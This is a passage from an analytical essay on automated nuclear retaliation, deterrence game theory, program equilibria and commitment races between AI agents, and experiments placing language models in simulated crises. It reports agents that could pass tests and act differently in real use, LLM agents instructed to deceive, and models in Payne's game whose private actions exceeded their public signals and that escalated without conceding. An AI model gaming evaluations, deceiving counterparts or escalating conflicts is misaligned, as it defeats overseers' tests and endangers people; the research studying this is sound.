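Lowther and McGiffin also considered three alternatives. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of attacking first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to attack, or place missiles close to its rivals so that they too had little warning and a reason to negotiate. They admitted that every option was risky and that artificial intelligence often failed. A computer can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but it can't practise on real nuclear wars. They worried less about which solution the government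 chose than about American planners' neglect of the loss of decision time.

Their strongest point is that leaders and communications may not survive the first minutes. But a state doesn't have to answer within six minutes if some of its weapons would survive, for instance on submarines. It could also use a system that waits for explosions, as Perimeter did. Luke O'Brien rejected their proposal a few weeks later in *Whither Skynet? An American "Dead Hand" Should Remain a Dead Issue* (O'Brien, 2019).

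Horowitz said, in a discussion that NTI's *Risky Business* summarizes, that governments were more likely to use autonomous systems in their nuclear forces if they doubted those forces would survive. In a wargame that the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider describes in Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, players who feared a complete breakdown of command often wanted to automate their nuclear launches. They rarely explained how they would do it, or whether they could do it before the crisis was over. The game was designed to be short and stressful, as a real crisis would be.

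### False alarms, speed and hacking

On 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet command centre reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, suspected a malfunction. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, he was suspicious because there were so few missiles and the early-warning radars had not picked them up. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellite system had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

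Petrov had no launch authority, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so we can't be sure that he prevented a war. The incident is better evidence that the danger of automation depends on what triggers it. A machine that waited for explosions on Soviet soil would not have reacted to the sunlight, but one that had to respond before the missiles landed, as in Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, might have. Its designers could make it wait for radar to confirm the satellite warning, as Petrov did, but the wait would use up some of the minutes that automation was supposed to save.

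A machine's warning can also be wrong because of the data behind it. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selective information that tended to confirm their fears, and this bias seems to have contributed to a Soviet nuclear alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983. Modern machine learning systems learn from examples, but there are hardly any real examples of nuclear attacks, so a warning system built this way would depend on simulated data. Horowitz discussed this problem in an episode of the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026).

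Having a person check the machine's conclusions may not be enough protection, because people tend to trust automated systems too much, a tendency known as automation bias. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes an experiment in which pilots told researchers that they wouldn't believe an automated warning of an engine fire without other evidence. In a simulator they believed the warning without any other evidence, and afterwards they told the researchers that there had been some. An officer in Petrov's position, waiting for radar to confirm an attack, might likewise imagine the confirming signal.

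Automated systems can also make a mistake worse before anyone has time to intervene. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of American shares within minutes. The market soon recovered, but nobody can reverse a nuclear strike.

Schwartz and Horowitz warn that hackers could exploit an automated launch system to start a war between two other countries. A rival could also try to disable the system, which would defeat the purpose of the commitment. If B thinks it can switch off A's machine, it may move in after all. B will also want to keep the weakness secret so that A doesn't repair it, and A may go on relying on a threat that B no longer fears.

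### What a false trigger costs

Suppose A holds the territory and concedes whenever B challenges it. There is a 10 per cent chance of a challenge each year, so A's expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 = 9. A then installs a machine that responds to any challenge with war, and the chance of a challenge falls to 1 per cent. If the machine never makes a mistake, A's expected payoff is

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 40 = 9.5.

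A has gained 0.5. Now let f be the chance that the machine starts a war in a year without a challenge. Each such mistake turns a payoff of 10 into −40, a loss of 50. The gain disappears when

0.99 × 50 × f = 0.5,

or when f is about 1 per cent.

| Machine | Chance of war | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| No false triggers | 1.0% | 9.5 | −0.4 |
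| False-trigger chance of 0.5% | 1.5% | 9.3 | −0.6 |
| False-trigger chance of 1% | 2.0% | 9.0 | −0.8 |
| False-trigger chance of 5% | 6.0% | 7.0 | −2.4 |

Even a perfect machine lowers the two sides' combined payoff. Without a machine, one side always has the territory, so the payoffs add up to 10. A perfect machine reduces the total to 9.1 because A gains less than B loses. If the chance of a false trigger is 1 per cent, A is no better off than without the machine, but it would face an 18 per cent chance of war over ten years.

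A machine that starts a nuclear war has to deter challenges far more reliably. Suppose war is worth −400 to A and the machine never makes a mistake. If a 1 per cent chance of a challenge remains, A's expected payoff is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 400 = 5.9, well below the 9 it can expect without the machine. A would gain from the machine only if it reduced the chance of a challenge below about one in 410.

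It would also be very hard to show that a machine was reliable enough. Testers would need about 300 years of operation without a false trigger to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance of one was below 1 per cent. They could simulate those years, but only with the kinds of error they had anticipated, and few programmers would have thought of sunlight on clouds in that alignment.

The case for automation is stronger if A would otherwise lose something much more valuable or if challenges are common, and weaker if an ordinary threat already deters most of them. A nuclear power whose rivals seldom attack it would gain little by automating retaliation and could lose a great deal.

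### Showing that a machine is in charge

All of this assumes that B believes the decision has been left to a machine. Horowitz argued in 2019 that this is difficult because a rival can count missiles or drones but can't see whether software controls them or whether anyone has switched it on. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* describes a talk in which he considered how the two main features of autonomous weapons, greater speed and less human control, might affect deterrence. A weapon's speed may harm an attacker who didn't know about it beforehand, but reduced human control can make a threat more credible only if the attacker knows about it.

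Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could demonstrate the system, announce that it was active or tell its rival privately. A demonstration would show that the machine could work, but the government could switch it off the next day. An announcement would put the leader's reputation at risk, though the evidence on audience costs gives little reason to expect that this would convince the rival. The government could also offer its rival the source code, but it would be afraid of revealing a weakness, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). The rival would also have no proof that the missiles were running that code.

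The rival may also doubt that any leader would give up so much control. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim to have automated retaliation would be easier to believe from a leader who was losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust his generals. Spies and intercepted messages might help confirm the claim.

B can be deterred without being certain that the machine is real and active. If A would concede without the machine, B should stay out as long as it puts that chance above 20 per cent, its critical risk. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly argue that a threat may work if the rival sees a reasonable chance that the machine exists.

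This makes bluffing attractive. If B can't tell real machines from false ones, and every government in A's position claims to have a real one, the claims deter B as long as more than one in five is true. Up to four governments can therefore bluff for each one that has really given up control. If more do so, B stops believing any of them, and the government that accepted the risks of automation ends up at war anyway.

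If A can override the machine, it can prevent a war that starts from a false alarm, but B may then move in, expecting A to use the override. Removing the override makes A's threat stronger but leaves A with no protection against mistakes. A might try to build an override that works only during false alarms, but someone would have to know which alarms were false, and A would have a strong reason to call a real alarm false once B had moved in.

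### Do automated threats frighten people more?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept the decision to launch for himself. In the other, artificial intelligence would launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detected NATO launching missiles or deploying strike aircraft.

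The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants, who each read one version. Those who read about the automated threat thought Russia was 12.3 percentage points more likely to use nuclear weapons if NATO defied it. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed defying Russia, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read that Putin would decide. Even so, 42 to 47 per cent of each group supported using missiles or aircraft.

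The automated version had included a sentence emphasizing that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence in a second study of about 1,060 people, in case it had exaggerated the effect. People still found the automated threat more credible. They were again somewhat less willing to defy it, but this time the difference was not statistically significant.

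In October 2024 they put the scenario to 117 members of Parliament, who read both versions in random order. The results were different:

| What the MPs thought | Putin decides | A machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Chance of nuclear use by mistake if NATO complies | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. But MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. The average change was only 0.18 on Schwartz and Horowitz's seven-point support scale. They suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they couldn't reason with the decision-maker, or may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. The survey provides no way to distinguish between these explanations, and with so few MPs the result may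 not hold up in another sample.

Making the threat explicitly nuclear raised MPs' estimates of the chance of nuclear use more than automating it did. After a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, MPs put the chance at 34.3 per cent. An explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control raised this by about four points, and automation added less than one more.

The perceived risk of mistakes matters as much as credibility, because the target also has to believe that complying will keep it safe. In the first study, automation also raised the perceived chance that Russia would mistakenly use nuclear weapons by more than 13 points, even if NATO complied. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might encourage a target to back down. This can work if backing down persuades the threatener to switch the machine off, but if the machine stays on, the danger remains after the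 target has complied.

In the common crisis, let a be the chance of war by mistake if B complies. Complying is then worth −40a instead of 0, and B should defy the threat if it puts the chance of war from doing so below

(10 + 40a) / 50 = 20 per cent + 0.8a.

If a is 26.3 per cent, B's critical risk is 41 per cent instead of 20. A state with these payoffs and the MPs' estimates would therefore narrowly choose to defy the threat, whether Putin or a machine was in control. The result is similar with the public's estimates. Automation raised the perceived danger of defying the threat by 12.3 points, but a 13-point rise in the danger of mistakes would raise B's critical risk by 10.4 points, which cancels most of the effect. People who answer surveys don't calculate like this, and they may have overstated the risk of accidents. Still, a rival will be less confident that obeying will keep it safe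 if the machine is prone to accidents.

The experiments are good evidence that an automated threat can affect people's opinions when they believe in it. They do not show that a real government could make its rival believe in one, because the scenario told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. Participants also did not have to negotiate with Moscow, consult allies or face the consequences of the decision. MPs know more about politics than most of the public, but few are nuclear experts, and the prime minister would not leave the decision to them. Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes in attitude modest and expect most leaders to avoid automating nuclear launches.

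### Drones and conventional forces

Automating ships, aircraft and air defences would be much less risky for a government than automating nuclear missiles, and could serve as a small step in brinkmanship. Pauly and McDermott objected that leaders can still decide to stop after an accident at sea or in the air. Autonomous forces might make some of those decisions before leaders had heard of the accident.

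Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues explored this possibility in a 2020 wargame for RAND. Players signaled resolve and commitment by changing how much autonomy their systems had. The systems' speed also led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. For example, a program may register only that an enemy ship has changed course, without inferring, as a captain might, what its crew meant by turning away.

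The players' signals would be harder to send in a real crisis, for the reason Horowitz gave. A destroyer looks the same whether or not its weapons need a human order to fire. If A gives its ships more autonomy and B doesn't notice, A has raised the risk of war without putting any pressure on B. A could announce the change, but B would have reason to doubt it, since A could make the same announcement without changing anything.

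Autonomous forces may also be a weaker deterrent because they have no crews. Schelling's garrison in Berlin was supposed to deter an attack because its soldiers could die, and Wong and colleagues concluded that crewed systems may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump said it would have made a big difference if anyone had been aboard. He approved air strikes in response but called them off before they began. The survey evidence on tripwires suggests that deaths would have increased the pressure on him less than Schelling assumed. But the wargame also suggested that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment, so a protector might be able to withdraw some of its people without alarming its allies.

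*Algorithmic Stability*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes later crisis games, held in early 2023, in which players were unsure how far a rival great power had integrated artificial intelligence into its forces. The researchers randomly varied the rival's level of integration, but this had no observable effect on strategy. Players continued to combine military, diplomatic and economic measures. If they responded so little to a rival's use of artificial intelligence in general, a government can't count on its autonomous weapons to influence a rival. But the games did not test an explicit threat of automatic retaliation.

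Automating conventional forces could also make governments more likely to automate nuclear retaliation. Horowitz has warned that fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory. A government that expects to lose its army or its command network within hours has a stronger reason to delegate nuclear retaliation in advance. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) warns that autonomous weapons, and software that advises commanders, create new routes to nuclear escalation even if people keep control of the nuclear weapons. Even a president who makes the final decision in person may have only a few minutes to do so if automated forces have already lost the conventional war.

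## Conditional commitments between AI agents

A government that automates its retaliation can't easily prove it, because its rival doesn't know which software the missiles are running. AI agents might prove their commitments more easily if each could examine the other's program before either acted. An agent could copy its rival's code and test it in a simulated crisis as well as read it, whereas a government has to infer its rival's intentions from speeches and troop movements.

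A conditional commitment depends on what the other side does or has committed to. A government can promise to yield if its rival yields, but neither can inspect the other's decision in advance. Two programs could each check the other's code and act on what they find, which makes conditional commitments easier to use.

### Programs that read each other

Most of the theory uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1, though both would prefer 3.

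In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's code as input and then acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) illustrates this with CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate and get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so cooperation is stable even if the game is played only once. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces CliqueBot back to work published in 1984.

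The same method makes compromise stable in the common crisis. Suppose both sides submit the same program, which yields to an exact copy of itself and stands firm against anything else. Both programs then yield, and each side gets 5. If A switched to a different program, B's would stand firm, and A would get 0 by yielding or −40 by fighting.

The program's weakness is that it compares only the text. If A's programmer renames a variable, the two programs still do the same things, but neither detects a match. This mistake lowers each player's payoff by 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and starts a war in the common crisis.

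A milder threat would limit the damage. If programs can act at random, a program needs to stand firm against a stranger only one time in ten. A rival that always stands firm then gets an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, no more than it would get by submitting the copy. If two of these milder programs fail to recognize each other, war follows only one time in a hundred.

### Looking at behaviour instead of text

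Later programs try to work out what the other program will do, however it is written. DupocBot, designed by Andrew Critch and colleagues, searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No program can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates, provided its proof system never proves anything false.

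It is harder to see what happens when DupocBot meets itself, since each copy seems to be waiting for the other. The answer comes from a result in logic called Löb's theorem:

1. If there is a short enough proof that the two copies cooperate, each will find it and cooperate.
2. The proof system can establish this first step, so it can prove the sentence "if a proof that they cooperate exists, they cooperate".
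3. Löb's theorem says that a system able to prove a sentence of this form can also prove that they cooperate.
4. The proof therefore exists, and both copies find it if they are allowed to search through long enough proofs.

The action a program takes when it finds no proof can determine whether it is exploited. Duclaux and colleagues considered DupocBot's mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. The two programs are identical except that cooperation and defection are swapped, so by symmetry they must take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot can't be exploited, so it must be the one that defects, which leaves the more trusting program with the worst payoff in the game.

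A program can also simulate its opponent and copy what it does. If both programs did only this, each would simulate the other simulating it, without end. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) assigns a default action, such as defection, to programs that never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids the endless loop by cooperating without simulating, with a small probability, and simulating its opponent the rest of the time. If that probability is 5 per cent, a chain of simulations between two such programs lasts 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each one before it copies the cooperation. With three players, each simulation can start two more, and the number of simulations may grow without limit.

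### What carries over to neural networks

Today's AI agents run on neural networks. Training a network produces billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell how the network will behave by reading them. Some of the theory still applies, though the part that relies on proof is the hardest to apply. A computer can check whether two sets of weights are identical, so an exact-copy rule would work between two agents built on the same network. The agents would also have to compare their instructions, because the same network can act very differently under different instructions. Simulation is possible too if A has B's weights or can send questions to B's network, and the program that copies its simulated opponent doesn't need to understand how that opponent works.

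Trial runs also have a weakness, which Duclaux and colleagues state as a theorem. If each side can always change what its program will do without changing anything the other side observes, the stable outcomes are the same as if neither could see the other's program. Their example is an agent that others can test only on certain inputs. If it can tell a test from real use, it can behave well in every test and differently afterwards. In a crisis between states, B's network might yield in a thousand simulated disputes and stand firm in the real one. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other.

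An agent might get round this by writing a short, ordinary program and handing the decision over to it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, similarly suggests in an April 2026 research agenda that agents could deploy subordinate agents bound to instructions that others can audit. The other side would still need proof that the short program controlled the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz found the same problem with showing a rival the source code of a launch system. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others need to verify only afterwards, which are more useful for promising a payment than for promising not to start a war.

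### The commitment race

Even if programs could read each other perfectly, that would not determine who gets what. A program equilibrium can give each player any feasible payoff that is at least what that player could guarantee alone. In the common crisis, a side can guarantee itself 0 by yielding, so an outcome in which A takes the whole territory is as stable as an equal split, and each side would like the other to adapt.

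Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat commitment as both a remedy and a danger. It can bind agents to cooperate when high stakes would otherwise tempt them to betray each other. But an agent can also use it to push risks and costs onto others, and one that binds itself to a cooperative policy may be exploited. Their example is the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose unlimited-shrimp offer some people blamed for its bankruptcy. They add that the ability to commit, used carefully, generally benefits the agent that has it. This doesn't mean two agents are better off if both have it.

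Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that such agents may bind themselves too early. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some agents choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose.
2. Such an agent will threaten another if it expects the other to give in without retaliating.
3. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless it worries enough about its reputation.
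4. Sometimes the stakes are so high, or reputation matters so little, that this worry won't stop it.
5. An agent that commits itself before the others do can therefore largely control what they do.
6. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit itself early, before it has learned or thought as much as it should.
7. Agents that commit themselves in ignorance of each other may lock in a disaster for all of them.

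When human governments race to commit, the winner is usually whoever acts first and publicizes it. The race Kokotajlo describes depends on what each agent knows rather than on clock time. An agent loses if it learns of its rival's commitment before making its own, even if it learns this only by working out what the rival would do. Reading the other side's code made cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here it can be a disadvantage. If B reads A's program and finds that it will always stand firm, B's best choice is to yield, so B may prefer not to read it.

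The third premise is the easiest to attack. Suppose B's program stood firm against any rival that had bound itself to take everything, and A knew this. The same commitment would then give A a payoff of −40, so A would have no reason to make it. But B's policy is itself an early commitment, and it works only if A learns of it before making its own commitment. B's designers also have to decide in advance which demands count as bullying.

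Kokotajlo shows how this could go wrong with two highly capable AIs, A and B, that each resolve to punish bullies but define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose they are dividing ten units of a resource, B can use no more than five, and both get nothing without a deal. The Nash solution gives each side 5 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6.7 and B 3.3, two thirds of the most each could gain. If each AI adopts the rule that favours it, A demands 6.7 units and B demands 5, which is more than the ten available, and each sees the other as the bully.

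Kokotajlo answers three objections. The first is that intelligent agents would see the danger and make wiser commitments. He replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have become wise. The second is that brutal threats and costly fights are rare among people today. He replies that such fights do happen, especially where there is no law, and that an AI might make a lasting commitment by changing its own code, prove it more easily than a person could, and be harder to punish. The third is that an AI that fell for this argument might fall for other silly arguments for acting at once, and so be too foolish to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it. He wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem, and his case rests on reasoning about ideal agents, with no evidence that real systems behave this way.

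A more confident reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, appeared in April 2025, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. It proposed that an agent should simply avoid simulating its rival until it has committed itself. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the claim, saying only that the method could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster. Greater intelligence may not prevent such overlaps. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that even extremely capable agents could start from different assumptions and so make incompatible demands.

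A protocol called *Boomerang* is meant to slow the race to commit first. No commitment binds until a compulsory delay has passed. Each side then confirms or withdraws its own commitment, depending on what the others decide. Two sides that had both pledged to stand firm could discover the clash and withdraw. The protocol relies on everyone having adopted it, because a rival outside it could still bind itself at once.

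### Revealing secrets on condition

Programs might also help a state in the position of Japan before the 1904 war, which couldn't prove its strength to Russia without revealing its plan. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proposes a device that lets agents reveal private information only under certain conditions.

Suppose a war between Japan and Russia would cost each country the equivalent of a tenth of the disputed territory. Japan puts its chance of winning at 50 per cent, so it would rather fight than accept less than 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 of the territory. Russia puts its own chance at 90 per cent, so it insists on at least 0.8, which leaves Japan no more than 0.2. If Russia knew the chances were even, it would accept as little as 0.4, and they could agree on any share for Japan between 0.4 and 0.6. But if Japan revealed its plan of attack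 to show this, Russia could prepare for the attack and offer even less. If programs negotiated for the two countries, Japan's could reveal the plan only to a Russian program that was bound to use it to reach a settlement.

DiGiovanni and Clifton set out conditions under which agents with this device can avoid waste without a mediator. In the example, Japan must be able to check that Russia's program will carry out its side of the bargain, and Russia must be able to check that the plan is genuine. The program must also keep the plan secret from the Russian army if the talks fail.

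### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a goal that a designer gives an agent so that anyone threatening the agent will target that goal instead of what the designer values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017.

Suppose A's government builds an AI to negotiate for it, and a rival can threaten to destroy a city, a loss of 40 for A. The designers make the AI treat the destruction of a particular worthless statue as a loss of 41, so the rival now has slightly more leverage if it threatens the statue instead. The AI gives in exactly as often as it would have to a threat against the city, so the rival loses nothing by the change. But if the AI refuses and the rival carries out its threat, A loses only the statue.

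This assumes that the rival believes the AI cares about the statue, which is hard to show if the AI is a neural network. The rival must also believe that A hasn't used the change to bargain harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment, because demands set afterwards would come from an AI that still had something to lose. A rival that wanted only to hurt A would ignore the statue.

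### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one side better off and nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) calls such a change safe if both sides can be sure of the improvement without predicting how the original dispute would have ended. In its example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. If both send armies, they fight a devastating war. The countries instead tell their representatives to send no armies, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as the war.

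In the common crisis, suppose that two unarmed demands would lead to an equal division:

| What the representatives do | Payoffs they act on | Payoffs the countries get |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Only A demands the territory | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Both demand the territory | −40, −40 | 5, 5 |

The representatives face the same choice as before, so each should still demand the territory one time in nine. Each country's expected payoff rises from 4.4 to 5, because the clashes, which happen one time in 81, no longer end in war. The countries can agree to the new arrangement even if each is convinced that the other would have backed down. Each would then expect 10 and reject a promise of 5 each, but the new arrangement still gives 10 to whichever of them is right.

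Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse than an alternative whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country's instruction must also apply only if the other country gives the matching one, since a country that disarmed alone would risk invasion.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid the need for representatives with artificial payoffs. Their players choose moves in a token game, which has no consequences of its own, and commit to real actions and payments that depend on the result. In one version of chicken, a clash is worth −9 to each player, while the winner of a contest gets 5 and the loser gets 1. The token game moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so a clash is worth −2 and losing is worth 3. The extra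 value comes from an option that one player would never normally choose but that produces a larger total to share.

The common crisis has no such surplus. Every peaceful outcome already divides the full 10, so neither player can get more unless the other gets less. Changing only the payoff from war would give the token game a different structure, and the players might then make bolder demands. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that safe improvements become possible in nearly every game where the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total if an outside party buys a contract tied to the result.

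The whole approach risks encouraging bolder demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) presents programs that renegotiate when their original demands would clash. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, neither side ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. In the common crisis, a clash would then be worth 0 instead of −40. If both sides knew this and chose their demands accordingly, each would always stand firm and both would get 0, less than the 4.4 they expected when they risked a real war.

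Each side therefore needs to know that the safeguard hasn't raised the other's demands. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé assume that each program can verify exactly how the other would have responded to different commitments. They also assume that an agent won't expect the arrangement to make rivals who reject it bargain harder. Agents might still insist on different safe improvements, which would create a new bargaining problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk also worries that an AI could make a crude early commitment that rules out a safe improvement later.

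### Language models that read each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could understand strategies written as code. They gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that acted at random were harder to predict.

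Newer models may well do better, but they would need high accuracy in a crisis. Suppose A's agent reads B's code and predicts that B will yield. A does better by standing firm than by yielding only if such predictions are wrong less than one time in nine, or about 11 per cent.

In a second experiment, pairs of agents based on the language model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played each other in ten-round games. After each game, the agents saw their opponent's program and could rewrite their own. Some agents were told only to maximize their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents didn't score much better than their opponents. The agents told not to deceive lost only a moderate amount to the other two types.

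The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first game. After that, the agents mostly adapted to what they had already seen of their opponents, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate evolution, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximized their score took over.

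These agents could replace their programs after every game and risked nothing worse than a low score. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether models can understand a commitment written in code than of whether they would bind themselves too early in a dangerous dispute. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test for that kind of mistake directly, by checking whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones. In *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) explains how he would run the tests. The Center's impression from informal use is that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material.

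## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have had language models play the leaders of hostile states to see how they respond to threats, which a model's ability to write a competent essay on Schelling doesn't show. If the models follow Schelling's theory, they should give way when they believe a threat and conceding would hurt less than war, and they should look for ways to make their own threats believable. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London says that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but he adds that models already advise human strategists.

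Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran an early experiment in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). All five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Each simulation had eight countries choosing from 27 actions over 14 days, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). The version of GPT-4 that escalated most was the only model not trained on people's scores of its answers. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, and nuclear attacks were rare. These models are now several generations old.

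### Payne's crisis game

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built a game that separates what a model announces from what it does. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. They led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. One had more nuclear weapons and the other a larger army. Each turn went as follows:

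1. Each model assessed the situation, including how far it could trust its rival.
2. It predicted the rival's next action.
3. It issued a public signal of what it would do and privately chose an action, which could be different. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population centres.
4. Both actions took effect together. The side that had chosen the more extreme one gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

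GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. At low levels of conflict, 84 per cent of Claude's actions matched its signals, but at higher levels its actions went further than its signals in 60 to 70 per cent of cases.

Payne's scoring exaggerates this contrast. He gave every option a number that the models couldn't see, and counted an action as matching the signal if the two were within 50 points. A model could announce limited sanctions, order air strikes and still count as consistent, because those options are only 40 points apart. Among the nuclear options, a difference of one step usually counted as a mismatch. But the scoring doesn't explain why Claude almost never did less than it had announced at those levels. Accidents built into the game made some actions more extreme, but they were too rare to explain the pattern.

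Claude tends to do more than it threatened, which is the opposite of bluffing. Like China's secret entry into Korea in 1950, this can surprise a rival but can't persuade the rival to back down beforehand.

The game was a poor test of commitment because the models had no way to bind themselves, such as by burning a bridge or making an enforceable bet. A model that acted against its signal risked only its reputation with the rival, since there were no voters or generals to punish it. The rival also saw each signal only on the next turn, together with the action it was supposed to announce. Payne found explicit reasoning about commitment in 62 to 85 per cent of games, depending on the model, and counts this as support for Schelling. It shows that the models can reproduce Schelling's argument, but the game gave them no means of applying it.

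### Threats that seldom worked

Rivals de-escalated after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level moves, which included both strikes and announcements that nuclear weapons were under consideration. For moves at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike, Payne reports 18 per cent in his main text but 4 cases out of 28, or 14 per cent, in an appendix. He does not compare these figures with how often rivals de-escalated after conventional moves, so we can't tell whether nuclear threats were ineffective or the models seldom de-escalated after any kind of move.

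The models also made 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and rivals de-escalated on the next turn in 27 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to carry them out, while Claude made 34 and usually followed through. Rivals de-escalated after 29 per cent of Claude's threats and 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's. If rivals had judged threats by past conduct, the gap should have been much larger. Claude made too few threats to rule out a real difference, but these figures give little sign that a reputation for following through made threats more effective.

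Eight of the 30 options were concessions, starting with symbolic gestures of restraint, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action the models took was to return forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

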